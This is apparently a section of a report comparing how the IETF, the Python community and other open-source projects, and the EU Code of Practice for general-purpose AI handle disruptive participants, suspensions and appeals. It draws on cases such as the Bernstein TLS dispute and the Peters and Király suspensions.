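The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone with an email address can join a working group's list and object to a draft, so the people who will have to build or use a technology can comment on it before it becomes a standard. At a July plenary meeting in Vienna, IETF chair Roman Danyliw said there were about 50,000 participants, counting by email address (IETF, 2026, transcript). About half had never been to a plenary meeting. Half of all participants come from industry and a fifth from academia. The IETF's written report for the meeting lists sessions on how AI agents should find and communicate with one another, so AI developers have a stake in how these groups run.

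Working groups decide by "rough consensus", which the chairs judge by asking whether the group has dealt with each objection, not by counting votes. The chairs can declare consensus while some people still disagree, but one engineer who finds a real flaw can stop a draft that a hundred others support.

This also gives leverage to someone who is merely persistent. If an objector claims that the group never answered a point, the chairs have to check whether that is true, and everyone else has to read the exchange. Before a draft moves towards publication, the chairs hold a "last call" for remaining objections, which gives the objector another chance to reopen the argument.

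### The rules from 2004

Under RFC 3934, the chairs of a working group could stop someone from posting to its list for up to 30 days. Before doing so, they normally had to speak to the person privately and then warn them in public.

Anything longer required a "posting rights action" under RFC 3683. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of area directors who supervise the working groups, asked the whole IETF to comment publicly on each proposed removal. A removal had no fixed end date. In June 2024 participants debated one of these proposals on a public list, with the name of the man facing removal in every email's subject line. One participant, Rob (*Last Call*, 2024), wanted people to be able to appeal moderation decisions through the usual channels and asked Lars Eggert to revive a shelved draft on moderation.

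Eggert and Eliot Lear later edited the new policy, *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026), and explain in an appendix what was wrong with the old rules. The IESG rarely used posting rights actions, which participants considered very heavy-handed. The chairs' procedure was too slow for quarrels that escalated quickly, and it covered only the chairs' own list, so they could do little about someone disrupting several lists. Chairs had no common definition of disruption, so they applied their own. On some general lists, people could complain only by writing to an anonymous address, which discouraged complaints. Neither procedure covered chat groups or GitHub, where working groups now do much of their work.

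The editors also criticised RFC 3934 for assuming that disruptive people are misguided and will change after someone reasons with them. Graduated sanctions have the same weakness.

### What counts as disruptive

RFC 9945 has no exact definition of disruption. Eggert and Lear begin with what chairs may not treat as disruptive. Engaged, respectful discussion within a forum's scope doesn't count, and neither does being outside the rough consensus. An appendix then gives examples of what may count:

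- discussing subjects outside the forum's scope
- uncivil commentary
- advertising unrelated conferences or events
- repeatedly arguing against a charter, the document that defines a working group's task, after the IESG has approved it
- "sealioning", or making incessant requests for evidence while remaining superficially polite

The examples are not binding, and the editors accept that moderators will have to make subjective judgements. Except for sealioning, the examples describe conduct that a chair can identify without knowing anyone's motive. The chairs of the TLS Working Group had already adopted a slightly broader rule for their own mailing list, which also treats repeating an argument without adding anything substantive as disruptive. That rule addresses obstruction more directly than anything in the appendix.

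### Who moderates

The IESG appoints the moderators and can remove them. The team starts with at least five people, ideally in enough time zones for one to respond within a few hours. Moderators may not sit on the IESG or the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), because those bodies hear appeals. Staff, contractors and board members of the IETF's administrative company are also ineligible.

Working group chairs still do most of the moderating. They must accept, acknowledge and track complaints about their own forums, but may delegate the rest of the work. The moderators step in when chairs do not respond in reasonable time or when someone disrupts several forums at once. Before acting, the moderators should normally contact the chairs. Chairs can change or cancel the moderators' actions after consulting them. The moderators run the IETF-wide discussion lists themselves.

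In June 2025, the IETF draft still assigned the central team to moderate all participation channels, a much larger job than it has in the final version. The final division of work makes use of the chairs' knowledge of their groups' technical arguments, but it leaves the moderators with little to do when a chair responds promptly and unfairly.

A separate team handles harassment. In the year to July 2026, it received 11 cases about public mailing lists or chat and two about in-person conduct.

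### What moderators can do, and whom they must tell

The policy gives four examples of measures: automated rate limits, approving messages before they appear, a private or public reprimand, and a temporary or indefinite suspension. Chairs and moderators may choose others, and they need not try them in any particular order. Eggert and Lear expect chairs and moderators to take the least action that will work, and write that the aim is to keep the forum open to everyone, not to punish. This approach is less formal than Ostrom's graduated sanctions, though a careful chair would probably escalate similarly.

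Moderators may not delete contributions, close accounts or police private messages. They also can't keep anyone out of an in-person or online meeting.

Moderators must immediately tell the affected person, the relevant chairs and the rest of the moderator team about any restriction. The IESG receives periodic reports, and the community gets totals. Other participants in the forum have to be told about a suspension only if it lasts more than 14 days or the suspended person asks for an announcement.

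Short suspensions can therefore stay private, whereas under the 2004 rules chairs normally warned a person in public before suspending them. But colleagues may notice that a critic has gone quiet without knowing why. It is also unclear whether the 14-day rule applies to someone whose messages need prior approval, since that person can still take part.

### Appeal and return

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the responsible area director, then to the IESG and finally to the IAB. Neither LessWrong nor the AI Alliance has a comparable appeals process. The IETF's process is only partly independent, because the IESG also appoints the moderators and approves their procedures.

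After a year, someone under an indefinite suspension can ask to return, and they can ask once a year after that. The request goes to whoever made the original decision, or to their successors. They can refuse, and the person cannot appeal the refusal.

The IETF's administrative company can also act outside all these rules if its lawyers advise that it must. This might happen after a credible threat of violence, or a credible threat of legal action that makes any contact on the lists risky. Neither the moderators nor the IESG can overrule the company, and only its board can review the decision.

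When the IETF met in July 2026, the IESG had just appointed the first six moderators under RFC 9945, but the policy was not yet in force. It takes effect only after the moderators have written detailed procedures and the IESG has approved them. Until then, the 2004 rules apply. In writing the procedures, the moderators will have to reconcile two of the policy's stated goals, consistent moderation across the IETF and the broadest possible latitude for moderators.

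### An invented complaint

Suppose RFC 9945 is in force and a working group is designing a way for AI agents to identify themselves to websites. One participant, Tomas, thinks the design will let large websites shut out small developers. For three weeks he answers almost every message with a polite request for data. By the time he has sent 70 emails, a colleague has complained to the chairs and the moderators.

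The chairs acknowledge the complaint and record it. Tomas's objection is within the group's scope, and being in the minority cannot count against him. But he has repeated about 30 requests that the group already answered, without explaining what was wrong with the answers. A chair writes to him privately and asks for a single message listing what he thinks is still unresolved. His message contains two good points. The next day he starts asking for data again, so the chairs limit him to two messages a day.

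Tomas then opens 15 issues on the group's GitHub page and takes the argument to two other mailing lists. Because he is now disrupting several forums, the moderators can act themselves. They contact the chairs and suspend him from all the forums for ten days. They tell him immediately, but they don't have to tell the other participants.

A colleague who shares Tomas's concern thinks the suspension is unfair and complains to the area director, who upholds it. The colleague then appeals to the IESG. Tomas's ten-day suspension will probably end before the IESG replies. A successful appeal would then clear his name and might restrain the chairs next time, but it would come too late to shorten the suspension.

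If a suspended participant returns and repeats the behavior, the chairs can suspend him indefinitely, and this time they have to tell the group. He can still join the group's meetings and ask for data there. After a year he can apply to the chairs to post again, and if they refuse, he has to wait another year.

### What the drafters disagreed about

MODPOD, the working group that wrote the policy, discussed a draft in March 2025. The minutes, *modpod* (2025), list the disputed points but not who took which side.

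One question was whether the policy should name sealioning. The word comes from a 2014 web comic in which a sea lion follows a couple into their home, politely demanding evidence for a passing remark. The term stayed in, but only in the appendix of non-binding examples. The Achmiz case illustrates the difficulty with it. A chair can count requests for evidence but can't observe whether someone's politeness is superficial, and asking for data is a normal part of an engineer's job. It would be safer for chairs to ask whether the group has already answered the question.

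Some participants also worried that a person could not appeal against a refusal to let them return. The final text kept this restriction, on the grounds that repeated appeals could overwhelm the IETF's processes. The concern about overload is reasonable, since Danyliw told the July 2026 meeting that participants had filed six appeals since the previous meeting, five of them about the TLS group. The suspended person can also appeal against the original suspension. But the people who imposed it may still be in charge a year later, and nobody else will check whether they seriously considered the request to return.

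The other questions had a mixture of outcomes:

| Question in March 2025 | Outcome in RFC 9945 |
|---|---|
| Should moderators have power over in-person meetings? | No |
| What does "fair" moderation mean? | Fairness is a goal, with no definition |
| How long should moderators keep records? Some suggested three years | No set period |
| What happens to people already suspended under the old rules? | The old rules continue to govern their return |
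| Who may not serve as a moderator? | Members of the main leadership bodies, and the administrative company's staff and contractors |

Keith Moore, a participant, objected more broadly that the policy would discourage people with minority views. A September 2025 email titled *Alert* circulated his argument that a group finds it easier to blame the person who raises an alternative view than to consider whether the view has merit. He thought that a competent engineering organisation should listen to marginal voices even when they are frustrated. The email also included a complaint that nobody had answered him before the draft went to last call.

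The final text only partly addresses Moore's concern. It protects people outside the consensus as long as they are engaged and respectful, but Moore was worried about frustrated people, who are often the first to stop being respectful.

### Daniel Bernstein and the TLS group

While the IETF was writing the new policy, chairs were using the 2004 rules against the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein. The technical argument is about ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Many systems already combine it with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. The TLS group was considering a draft that would specify ML-KEM alone, which Bernstein regards as an unnecessary security risk.

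Lee (2026), *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a July 2026 email that took his side, summarised the technical arguments: the combined version adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time, and researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for post-quantum encryption, in 2022. Supporters of the draft answer that several software libraries already offer ML-KEM alone, that government suppliers want a specification to refer to, and that an RFC would let the group attach security advice.

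The TLS chairs publicly warned Bernstein about repeated disruption in December 2024. He appealed the next day in *Complaint regarding threat* (Bernstein, 2024), writing that another participant had also called the warning excessive. The IESG told him to start with the area director, who rejected the complaint. He then appealed to the IESG again, and it upheld the warning in March 2025.

Bernstein argued that the chairs should have warned him privately first. In *Appeal Re* (2025), the IESG pointed to an exception for behaviour that chairs have to stop immediately, and said it deferred to their wide discretion. It also agreed with the chairs that he had continued a discussion they had already ruled did not belong on the list. But it did not explain why this was too urgent for a private email, a weakness in an otherwise detailed response. Paul Wouters, the area director who had rejected the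 complaint, did not take part in the decision.

In August 2025 Bernstein appealed against a restriction in MODPOD itself. He had raised criminal antitrust law on the group's list, and the chair had asked participants to stop discussing it. The IESG's *Complaint regarding censorship of MODPOD list* (2025) upheld the chair after seven weeks because the subject was outside the group's charter. This was an ordinary ruling on scope, but it is understandable that someone who thought the moderation rules might be unlawful would want to discuss that with the people writing them.

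Another dispute was about copyright. Bernstein added notices to his emails forbidding anyone to modify them, and said that the IETF's rules gave contributors this option. In October 2025, Danyliw told him that the IESG would ignore his restrictions on the text of an appeal (Danyliw, 2025, *Complaint to IESG regarding AD decision*). According to Bernstein, the IESG had also threatened 30-day bans for people who repeatedly used the notices (Bernstein, 2025, *Complaint to IAB regarding IESG decisions*).

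The TLS chairs held a last call on the ML-KEM draft in November 2025. At least eight participants objected, and the chairs concluded that there was no consensus to publish it as it stood. They started a second last call on a revised draft in February 2026. *Complaint regarding recent TLS chair actions* (Bernstein, 2026) argued that the revision did not address the earlier objections and that opponents now had to repeat those objections or risk having the chairs ignore them. Bernstein also accused the chairs of censoring the list.

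On April 8, after four public warnings, the chairs began holding D. J. Bernstein's messages for approval. In *Notice of Moderation for Postings by D. J. Bernstein* (Salowey, 2026), one of the chairs wrote that the measure would last 30 days and cited continued disruption and the IESG's policy on copyright notices. The chairs promised to release messages that were on topic and not disruptive, though this could take up to two working days. The measure was milder than the complete suspension they could have imposed under RFC 3934.

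Bernstein's messages also needed approval during a third last call, which ended on July 8. Lee objected that the chairs were silencing Bernstein over a copyright footnote at the stage when the IAB had told him to raise his technical objections. A reply in the same thread, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, defended the process, pointing out that a last call is not a vote and that chairs can ignore dozens of people who join only to oppose a draft.

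The two sides also argued over an IAB ruling. Lee repeatedly quoted its finding that an area director's first account of an earlier decision "did not accurately describe the record". Another email in the thread quoted the rest of the sentence, where the IAB added that a more precise account had followed. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Wouters (2026) called Lee's quotation misleading and passed on a clarification from the IAB.

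Seven others had opposed publication in November, and the chairs had agreed that there was no consensus, so Bernstein's technical view was not a fringe position. A delay of two working days is also a handicap in a last call of about two weeks, like the second one. But other opponents of the draft continued to post their objections, which suggests that the chairs were not suppressing the objection itself. The chairs had warned Bernstein several times. A public log of how long they held each message, and which ones they rejected, would help outsiders judge whether they kept their promise.

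By July someone had filed an appeal against the moderation, citing RFC 9945 even though the policy was not yet in force. The IETF's report for that month's meeting lists no response to the appeal.

The chairs who decide whether Bernstein's messages appear also decide whether the group has reached consensus on a draft he opposes. RFC 9945 would not change this, because chairs remain the first people to moderate their own lists. However, the chairs can delegate, so they could ask someone with no part in the ML-KEM argument to review his messages.

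## Python and machine-learning software projects: fixed-term suspensions

Many AI developers write their software in Python and depend on open-source libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, that outsiders help to maintain. The people who run these projects make disciplinary decisions that other contributors argue about in public. The Python community has recently suspended two well-known participants. Tim Peters, who had worked on the language for about 30 years, received a three-month suspension in 2024, and Franz Király, a developer of machine-learning software, received an 18-month suspension in 2025.

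LessWrong suspended two users until they agreed on terms, so nobody knew how long the suspensions would last. A fixed-term suspension has a known end date and can let someone return without admitting anything. But someone has to choose the length, and in both Python cases other participants thought it was badly chosen.

### Who decides

The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, runs the main discussion forum. A small team of employees and volunteers moderates it. Under the foundation's *Community Guidelines*, they can hide posts, slow or lock a topic, and temporarily stop someone from posting. Before suspending anyone, they should consult one another and explicitly warn the person, except in egregious cases. Users who disagree with a decision can message the moderators and then write to the foundation's conduct working group. The guidelines forbid public posts that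 confront moderators about their decisions, though the moderators have tolerated many.

Under the procedure the Python Software Foundation had in April 2024, the working group investigates reports of code of conduct violations. Members with a conflict of interest withdraw, and the rest need a two-thirds majority to recommend a sanction. The moderators accept the recommendation or explain why they disagree. The group then writes to the accused person and may reconsider after reading the reply, but there is no separate appeal. Kiesler and colleagues recommended giving people a chance to argue their case. That chance is more useful before the vote, because afterward the members would have to reverse themselves.

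Core developers, the volunteers the project trusts to change Python itself, elect a steering council of five. Under the Python core team's *PEP 13* (2018), the council can enforce the code of conduct by a simple majority, but needs two-thirds to expel a core developer. PEP 13 also recommends setting up a conduct committee rather than having the council rule on individual cases. With Peters, the working group made a recommendation and the council decided.

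### The charges against Tim Peters

In mid-2024 the foundation proposed letting its board remove Fellows, members honoured for their service, for breaking the code of conduct. The membership would no longer have to vote on each removal. Peters, who had helped found the organisation and sat on its board for 13 years, questioned the change at length on the forum. In July the foundation complained in *Python's Supportive and Welcoming Environment is Tightly Coupled to Its Progress* (2024) that the arguments had been alienating. It reported that 45 of about 1,000 subscribers had left the members' voting list, and it restricted the list to announcements.

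The council announced its decision in *Three month suspension for a Core Developer*. It did not name Peters, but other developers soon worked out who it meant. Peters lost access to the forum and the right to change Python's code. According to zahlman's *An open letter to the PSF CoC WG*, the suspension ran from August 7 to November 1. Zahlman, a critic of the working group, had been permanently banned from the forum that July.

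The council quoted ten charges from the working group. The first was that Peters had written 47 of the 177 posts in the bylaws topic and had created "an atmosphere of fear, uncertainty, and doubt". The working group also accused him of defending the concepts of "reverse racism" and "reverse sexism", alluding to slurs, making light of sexual harassment, and speculating about people's motives and mental health. Peters rejects almost all the charges as baseless. In *Shedding light on a three-month suspension*, a forum discussion of the case, he wrote that he had never mentioned reverse sexism, and he asked for links to the posts in question.

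Only the first charge includes a number that anyone could check. Seven of the ten use "may", "could" or "potentially", as in the claim that discussing other people's bans "may be seen as publishing private information without permission". One commenter asked who would see it that way. The working group also argued that the controversy "was blown out of proportion" because 81 percent of voters later supported the most controversial change. This is a poor argument, because being on the losing side of a vote does not make someone disruptive. The IETF's new policy explicitly protects people outside the consensus. The complaint about Peters's share of the posts was fairer, because he had written more than a quarter of the discussion and the forum's guidelines call for leaving room for others.

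A council member told critics that no single incident had led to the suspension. The member said the ten items were examples of an overall style that had harmed several people, and that the council had first spoken to Peters privately but had seen no willingness to improve. One colleague disputed some of the charges but found the general complaint believable, because a sardonic tone is risky for someone who posts a lot in a heated discussion of difficult subjects. Another rejected all the charges and argued that complaints could justify an investigation but were not evidence of misconduct.

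Part of this argument was avoidable. One participant rewrote the ten charges as five short ones, leaving out the items people were most likely to contest and most of the adjectives. The shorter list was easier to understand and contained less for critics to attack.

Another council member compared the decision to one by a company's human-resources department, where bystanders never learn everything. McDonough's *Ban Transparency from Tim Peters* described officials telling critics that only they and Peters had all the facts. Confidentiality protects people who complain, and some of the relevant messages were on private lists. But a link to a public post would not reveal who had complained about it, so Peters's request was reasonable for any charge based on public posts. He later published an account of his contacts with the officials, but it left out his email exchange with the council.

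### Cooling off or punishment

The council called the suspension "an attempt at corrective action". In 2020 it had suspended another core developer for the same length of time, removing their commit rights and access to the project's discussion spaces (*Notification of a three-month ban from Python core development*). In 2021 the council banned a different participant for a year. Brett (2021), a council member, explained that the person had already had a three-month suspension in which to think about how they communicated, and that it did not seem to have been long enough.

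Peters's suspension came late for a cooling-off period, though. He said he had stopped posting in the foundation's section of the forum two weeks earlier and had told the working group that he did not intend to post there again. He said the council answered that "it takes the wheels of bureaucracy a little time to process these things". The moderators had already closed the bylaws topic, and the members had voted. The council started a new argument by publishing ten charges against Peters when he could not reply on the forum.

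The suspension also interrupted technical work unrelated to the bylaws. One colleague postponed a decision about code that Peters had written more than 20 years earlier, because only Peters knew the background. A cooling-off period would probably have let him keep working on code. Under the definitions used here, the suspension was a sanction, even if the council hoped he would use the time to reflect.

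The suspension may have changed Peters's behaviour. After his return, he said that he had completely changed his posting style and now replied to much less. He thought that the ban had had some good outcomes, but that the council could have achieved them with far less damage. He continued to dispute the charges for months. In early 2025 a council member told him in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension* that he had deserved the suspension and seemed not to have learned from it.

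The two were arguing at the time about an offer to remove the charges from the original announcement. The council had asked Peters privately whether he wanted this. He first replied that it was better for him personally if the charges stayed visible, but he also wrote "by all means, redact away". The council interpreted his reply as a refusal and left the charges in place without asking him to clarify.

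Both sides believed the affair had driven people away. Peters wrote in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension* that one core developer had quit partly because of it and that one Fellow had resigned the honour. The Python Steering Council's *Steering Council Updates for August 2024* record a discussion of a core developer's resignation but give no reason for it. One of Peters's critics argued in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension* that technical communities lose people when popular members wear everyone else down. The only departures anyone counted were those of the 45 people who left the voting list, and that figure does not show whose emails had put them off.

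The core developers' silence was also hard to interpret. One forum user understood that none of them had seconded a motion of no confidence in the council, and took this as support for its decision. Another replied that anyone considering seconding it might have feared suspension. The council had meanwhile discussed creating a separate body for social matters, which would have let its members concentrate on the language.

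### Slowing or closing a thread

Moderators of the Python forum can calm an argument without judging anyone in it by using "slow mode", which lets each participant post in a topic only once every few hours. This limit applies to everyone in the discussion, whereas LessWrong's limit of three comments per post applied only to Achmiz. With a gap of six hours, Peters would have needed at least eleven and a half days to write his 47 posts, and everyone else could have posted as often as he did. However, someone with a useful correction has to wait as long as the person causing the trouble, and a determined participant can move to another topic.

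A critic of the suspension drew the same distinction in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension*. He argued that moderators who want people to ease off a subject slow the thread, and do not need a list of offences to do so. One participant recalled that the moderators had slowed and locked threads during the summer's disputes. A core developer thought they should have stepped in before anyone's behaviour became a problem. A council member agreed that earlier intervention would have been ideal but said it would take paid, full-time moderators, which the community did not have.

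The forum's software can also close a topic temporarily when users flag many of its posts. It once closed the discussion of Peters's suspension for four hours and reopened it automatically. A four-hour closure is much closer to an ordinary cooling-off period than a three-month suspension, and no official had to decide who was at fault. However, users can abuse the system by flagging arguments they dislike. One participant had considered volunteering for a Python project but lost interest after seeing flags on several posts that seemed fairly harmless.

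Closing a thread permanently affects dissent more seriously. In *Discussion of moderation policies*, moderators ended a debate about their moderation by ruling further discussion off-topic. They thought people were repeating themselves, which may well have been true, but they were also ending criticism of their own decisions. They directed anyone who was still concerned to private messages.

### Franz Király's 18 months

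Király helped found sktime, a library for applying machine learning to time series. In 2025 he stood for election to the foundation's board. After the election, the forum's moderators announced in *Suspension of Franz Király* that they had suspended him for 18 months because of repeated violations after multiple warnings. They had waited to avoid interfering with the campaign. They wrote that candidates could campaign to disrupt the status quo but still had to follow the code of conduct.

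The announcement does not describe the violations, and Király could not answer in the thread because suspended users cannot log in. (Achmiz had two weeks to defend himself under the announcement of his ban.) The public case against Király therefore consists mainly of other people's impressions. One participant admitted he had lost patience with Király but thought some of Király's questions were valid and the posts he had read were no worse than "rude" and "time wasting". Peters, who had corresponded with Király, wrote in *Suspension of Franz Király* that 18 months seemed disproportionate.

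The moderators had a good reason to wait, since suspending a candidate during a campaign can look like an attempt to decide the election. They said they had dealt with individual posts in the meantime, but their announcement mentions no shorter suspension between the warnings and the 18-month suspension. One user suggested a fixed scale on which three moderated posts in a month would bring a one-week suspension, the next suspension would last two weeks, and so on. Such a scale would be especially useful during an election, because moderators who follow a rule they published beforehand are harder to accuse of targeting a candidate.

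Király's suspension was six times as long as Peters's, yet fewer people reviewed it. The moderators acted without consulting the conduct working group, which their guidelines allow. They said afterwards that they would ask the group how to handle future elections. Requiring a second opinion for any suspension above a certain length would make more sense.

Peters alleged that a moderator had substantially changed one of Király's posts earlier in the year. Another user who had taken part in that discussion did not remember this, and the post had disappeared, so they could not check it. IETF moderators are not allowed to delete contributions, so both sides of a dispute there can consult the record.

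A former moderator of a large Reddit forum raised a different problem in *Suspension of Franz Király*. When a forum makes a suspension public, the suspended person has to either admit fault in public or defend their conduct even harder. Peters's months of argument over the ten charges fit this description. The IETF's new policy avoids the problem for short suspensions by allowing them to stay private.

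Several people in the thread did not know who could change the moderation rules. One of them had earlier asked a moderator to reopen a locked discussion of possible improvements. By this user's account, the moderator was sympathetic and asked for a plan, and the user offered to collect suggestions, check a summary with the group and send it to whoever was in charge. The moderator did not reply, and the user did not want to be a nuisance by asking again.

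### Codes of conduct in other software projects

Suspensions like these are rare. According to its yearly totals, Fedora, which develops a version of the Linux operating system, opened 106 reports between 2020 and 2025 and issued 23 warnings, four suspensions and two bans. The code of conduct committee for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, received only three reports between April and September 2025 (Shuah, 2025, *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025*). It also lifted a developer's ban when the term expired.

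The Python working group received 20 reports about 16 separate issues in 2024, according to the foundation's *Code of Conduct WG transparency report 2024*. A quarter of the issues came from a single dispute, the discussions about voting, and the group recommended enforcement in two of those four. The totals don't include people who put up with bad behaviour or left without reporting it.

GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, shows them a checklist of recommended documents that includes a code of conduct. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026) point out in *From Collaboration to Regulation* that a project can complete the checklist with little guidance on what its rules should contain. They studied the written rules of three large deep-learning projects, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle. They sorted the rules in 109 documents into 17 themes, using a classification that Ostrom developed for institutions,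 then traced the documents' history through more than 1,700 recorded changes.

All three projects had similar rules about how to submit code and what they would accept. These rules generally appeared early and changed often. Rules about roles and hierarchy differed more between the projects, and many came later. This order makes sense for a project that wants working software, but a growing project could have detailed formatting instructions for contributions before it has decided who can remove a contributor. Qiu and colleagues examined only the projects' written rules, so their results do not show how often anyone enforced them.

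Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, studied behaviour directly in more than 124,000 GitHub conversations. They defined a conversation as toxic if its language was hostile, dismissive or mocking enough to make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. Harsh but professional technical criticism did not count. A small language model labelled each conversation and scored it on eight features, such as dismissiveness and rising tension. A second program used those scores to predict which labels were wrong, and people checked those labels, about 1.5 percent of the total.

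The researchers first tested this method on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. The second program caught 69 percent of the language model's mistakes. A much larger model that they tried separately missed half of the 202 toxic conversations. The second program relied most on signs of rising tension and very little on open hostility towards a person, which suggests that open insults are comparatively easy to label. Similarly, Peters's colleagues disagreed more about the overall effect of his posts than about any single insult.

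Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies that were much smaller. One examined 100 GitHub issues, which are threads for reporting bugs or requesting changes, and found that toxic comments often targeted people more than code. Another examined 205 issues that maintainers had locked. Many of the toxic ones had escalated from a misunderstanding or a disagreement about code. Maintainers lock only about 0.22 percent of issues, so locked threads are probably an unusual sample of arguments on GitHub.

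### Machine-written contributions

AI models have made contributions much easier to write than to review. A member of the committee that runs Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines of code that he had generated with Anthropic's Claude Code. In response, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) describe this case in *To Ban or not to Ban?* and analyse the rules of 67 projects. They found 37 of the projects by screening the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, and the other 30 by following references from the first group.

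Some of these projects refuse AI-written contributions, in some cases because nobody can be sure where the code came from or who owns it. Others accept them if contributors disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for the result, and others apply the same quality standards to all code. A few have temporarily stopped accepting outside contributions. Like closing a thread, this protects reviewers without accusing anyone, but it shuts out careful contributors along with careless ones. Yang and colleagues selected projects that already had rules, so their sample cannot show how common each approach is.

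Automated contributions can also disrupt a project when nobody means any harm. One of the *Transparency reports* from postmarketOS, an operating system for phones, describes a person who had automated the creation of changes and overwhelmed the project's testing system. The conduct team treated this as a potential denial-of-service attack, "even if not executed in bad faith", blocked the account and asked the person to explain. Habryka had also compared Achmiz's questions to a denial-of-service attack, but the extra work in that case was his own estimate. The postmarketOS team could see that its system was overloaded, and it could act without deciding what the person had intended.

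The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, have gone further by keeping a public list of contributors they have denounced for submitting poor AI-written work. People on the list can no longer contribute to Ghostty, and other projects may reuse the list. This could save volunteers from having to identify the same careless contributors separately. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because someone listed unfairly may have to persuade every project that copied their name to remove it.

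A fixed-term suspension ends on a known date, but if other projects have copied the suspended person's name to their own lists, it can stay there after the first project removes it. Projects that share names could reduce this risk by including the reason, a link to the contribution and an expiry date. They would still have trouble with people who open new accounts, so a shared list would probably most affect contributors who work under their real names.

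## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: independent chairs between opposed groups

The European Commission made it difficult to disrupt the drafting of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by choosing at the start who could take part, who could speak and who would write the text. About a thousand people joined, including AI developers, human rights groups and copyright holders, and many of them wanted incompatible things. The Commission does not appear to have suspended or expelled anyone, but participants argued about which side had better access to the experts writing the Code.

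### What a company signs

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the Code explains how to fulfil them. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while a longer chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the European Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, though the Commission may count it in a company's favour when setting a fine.

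### Four working groups and thirteen chairs

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, invited applications at the end of July 2024 and held an online kick-off meeting two months later. Participants could join any of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Those three dealt with how to identify and assess the risks, how to reduce them technically, and how companies should manage them internally.

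The AI Office appointed thirteen unpaid experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) required them to declare their interests and to have no financial or other interests that could affect their impartiality. Most were computer scientists or researchers in AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. The AI Office had planned to make one of them responsible for keeping the four working groups consistent but never did, and the chapters came to differ in style and structure.

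In each round, the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups, collected written comments and met the model providers in separate workshops. They published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and on March 11, 2025. The AI Act required a finished Code by May 2, but the final version came out on July 10, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the providers' duties took effect.

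The Commission has given two different figures for the number of participants. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the kick-off. When the Code was finished, the Commission put the number of participants at more than 1,400. The AI Office gave the same figure for everyone "involved in the drafting process" in a farewell email, which CEPIC, a picture agencies' association, reprinted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The lower figure began as attendance at one meeting, while the higher one covers about ten months of work and includes representatives of national governments. That probably explains most of the gap, although the Commission had also used "around 1000" for a total that included governments and observers. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

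### Limiting disruption without sanctions

Anyone who wanted to take part had to apply by August 25, 2024. AI companies and other businesses had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society and copyright groups had to be present in the EU and represent the people the Code would affect. Academics needed relevant expertise but could live anywhere. The AI Office also required organisations to join the EU's public register of lobbyists and encouraged those that spoke only for themselves to work through a representative body.

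These rules made it hard to pack the meetings. Opponents of a draft could not recruit supporters to join a working group after the deadline, whereas they can recruit supporters to join an IETF mailing list.

The AI Office also controlled who spoke. For the discussions of the first draft, it promised to invite "a balanced set of stakeholders" to make remarks, according to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Everyone else could answer polls and submit questions through Slido, an online tool that lets an audience vote on questions. Officials usually took the ten most popular questions. Participants could not unmute themselves or message one another in a chat, but they could react to a speaker with emojis.

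Some restriction of this kind was unavoidable. If 250 people had each spoken for two minutes at a working group meeting, it would have lasted more than eight hours. But such restrictions can also spare officials awkward moments. Participants told the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that officials sometimes avoided controversial questions, and that people had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion.

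Most of the detailed argument took place in writing. Participants generally had about two weeks to comment on a draft, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first one, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Someone who sent long, repetitive objections would have wasted the chairs' time but not the other participants', whereas on an IETF mailing list the whole group would have received them.

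The chairs' power over the text probably did the most to prevent obstruction. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground, but the chairs didn't need consensus to finish a draft. The invented delegate who objected to every version of a cybersecurity test could have objected to all three drafts of the Code without delaying any of them. The chairs had much more power than the neutral co-chair whom the World Wide Web Consortium recruited for its dispute over Do Not Track. Facilitators in experiments usually have less power too, because they guide a discussion but don't write its conclusions.

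These restrictions applied to whole categories of participants, so nobody had to decide whether a particular person was acting in bad faith. They also limited dissenters as much as disruptive people. Daniel Bernstein knew that the TLS chairs were holding his messages, and he could appeal. But a participant in the Code who never got to speak had no decision to appeal, and could not easily tell whether officials had rejected their question or run out of time.

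### Confidentiality and exclusion

In its call, the AI Office included no clause on removing participants after admission and imposed no duty of confidentiality on them, and it warned them that it might publish their names. The AI Office could presumably have withdrawn an invitation, but participants had no written standard for when this might happen. People at the IETF and in the Python community argued over moderators' decisions even with written standards, so expelling someone from the Code's drafting process would have been very hard to defend.

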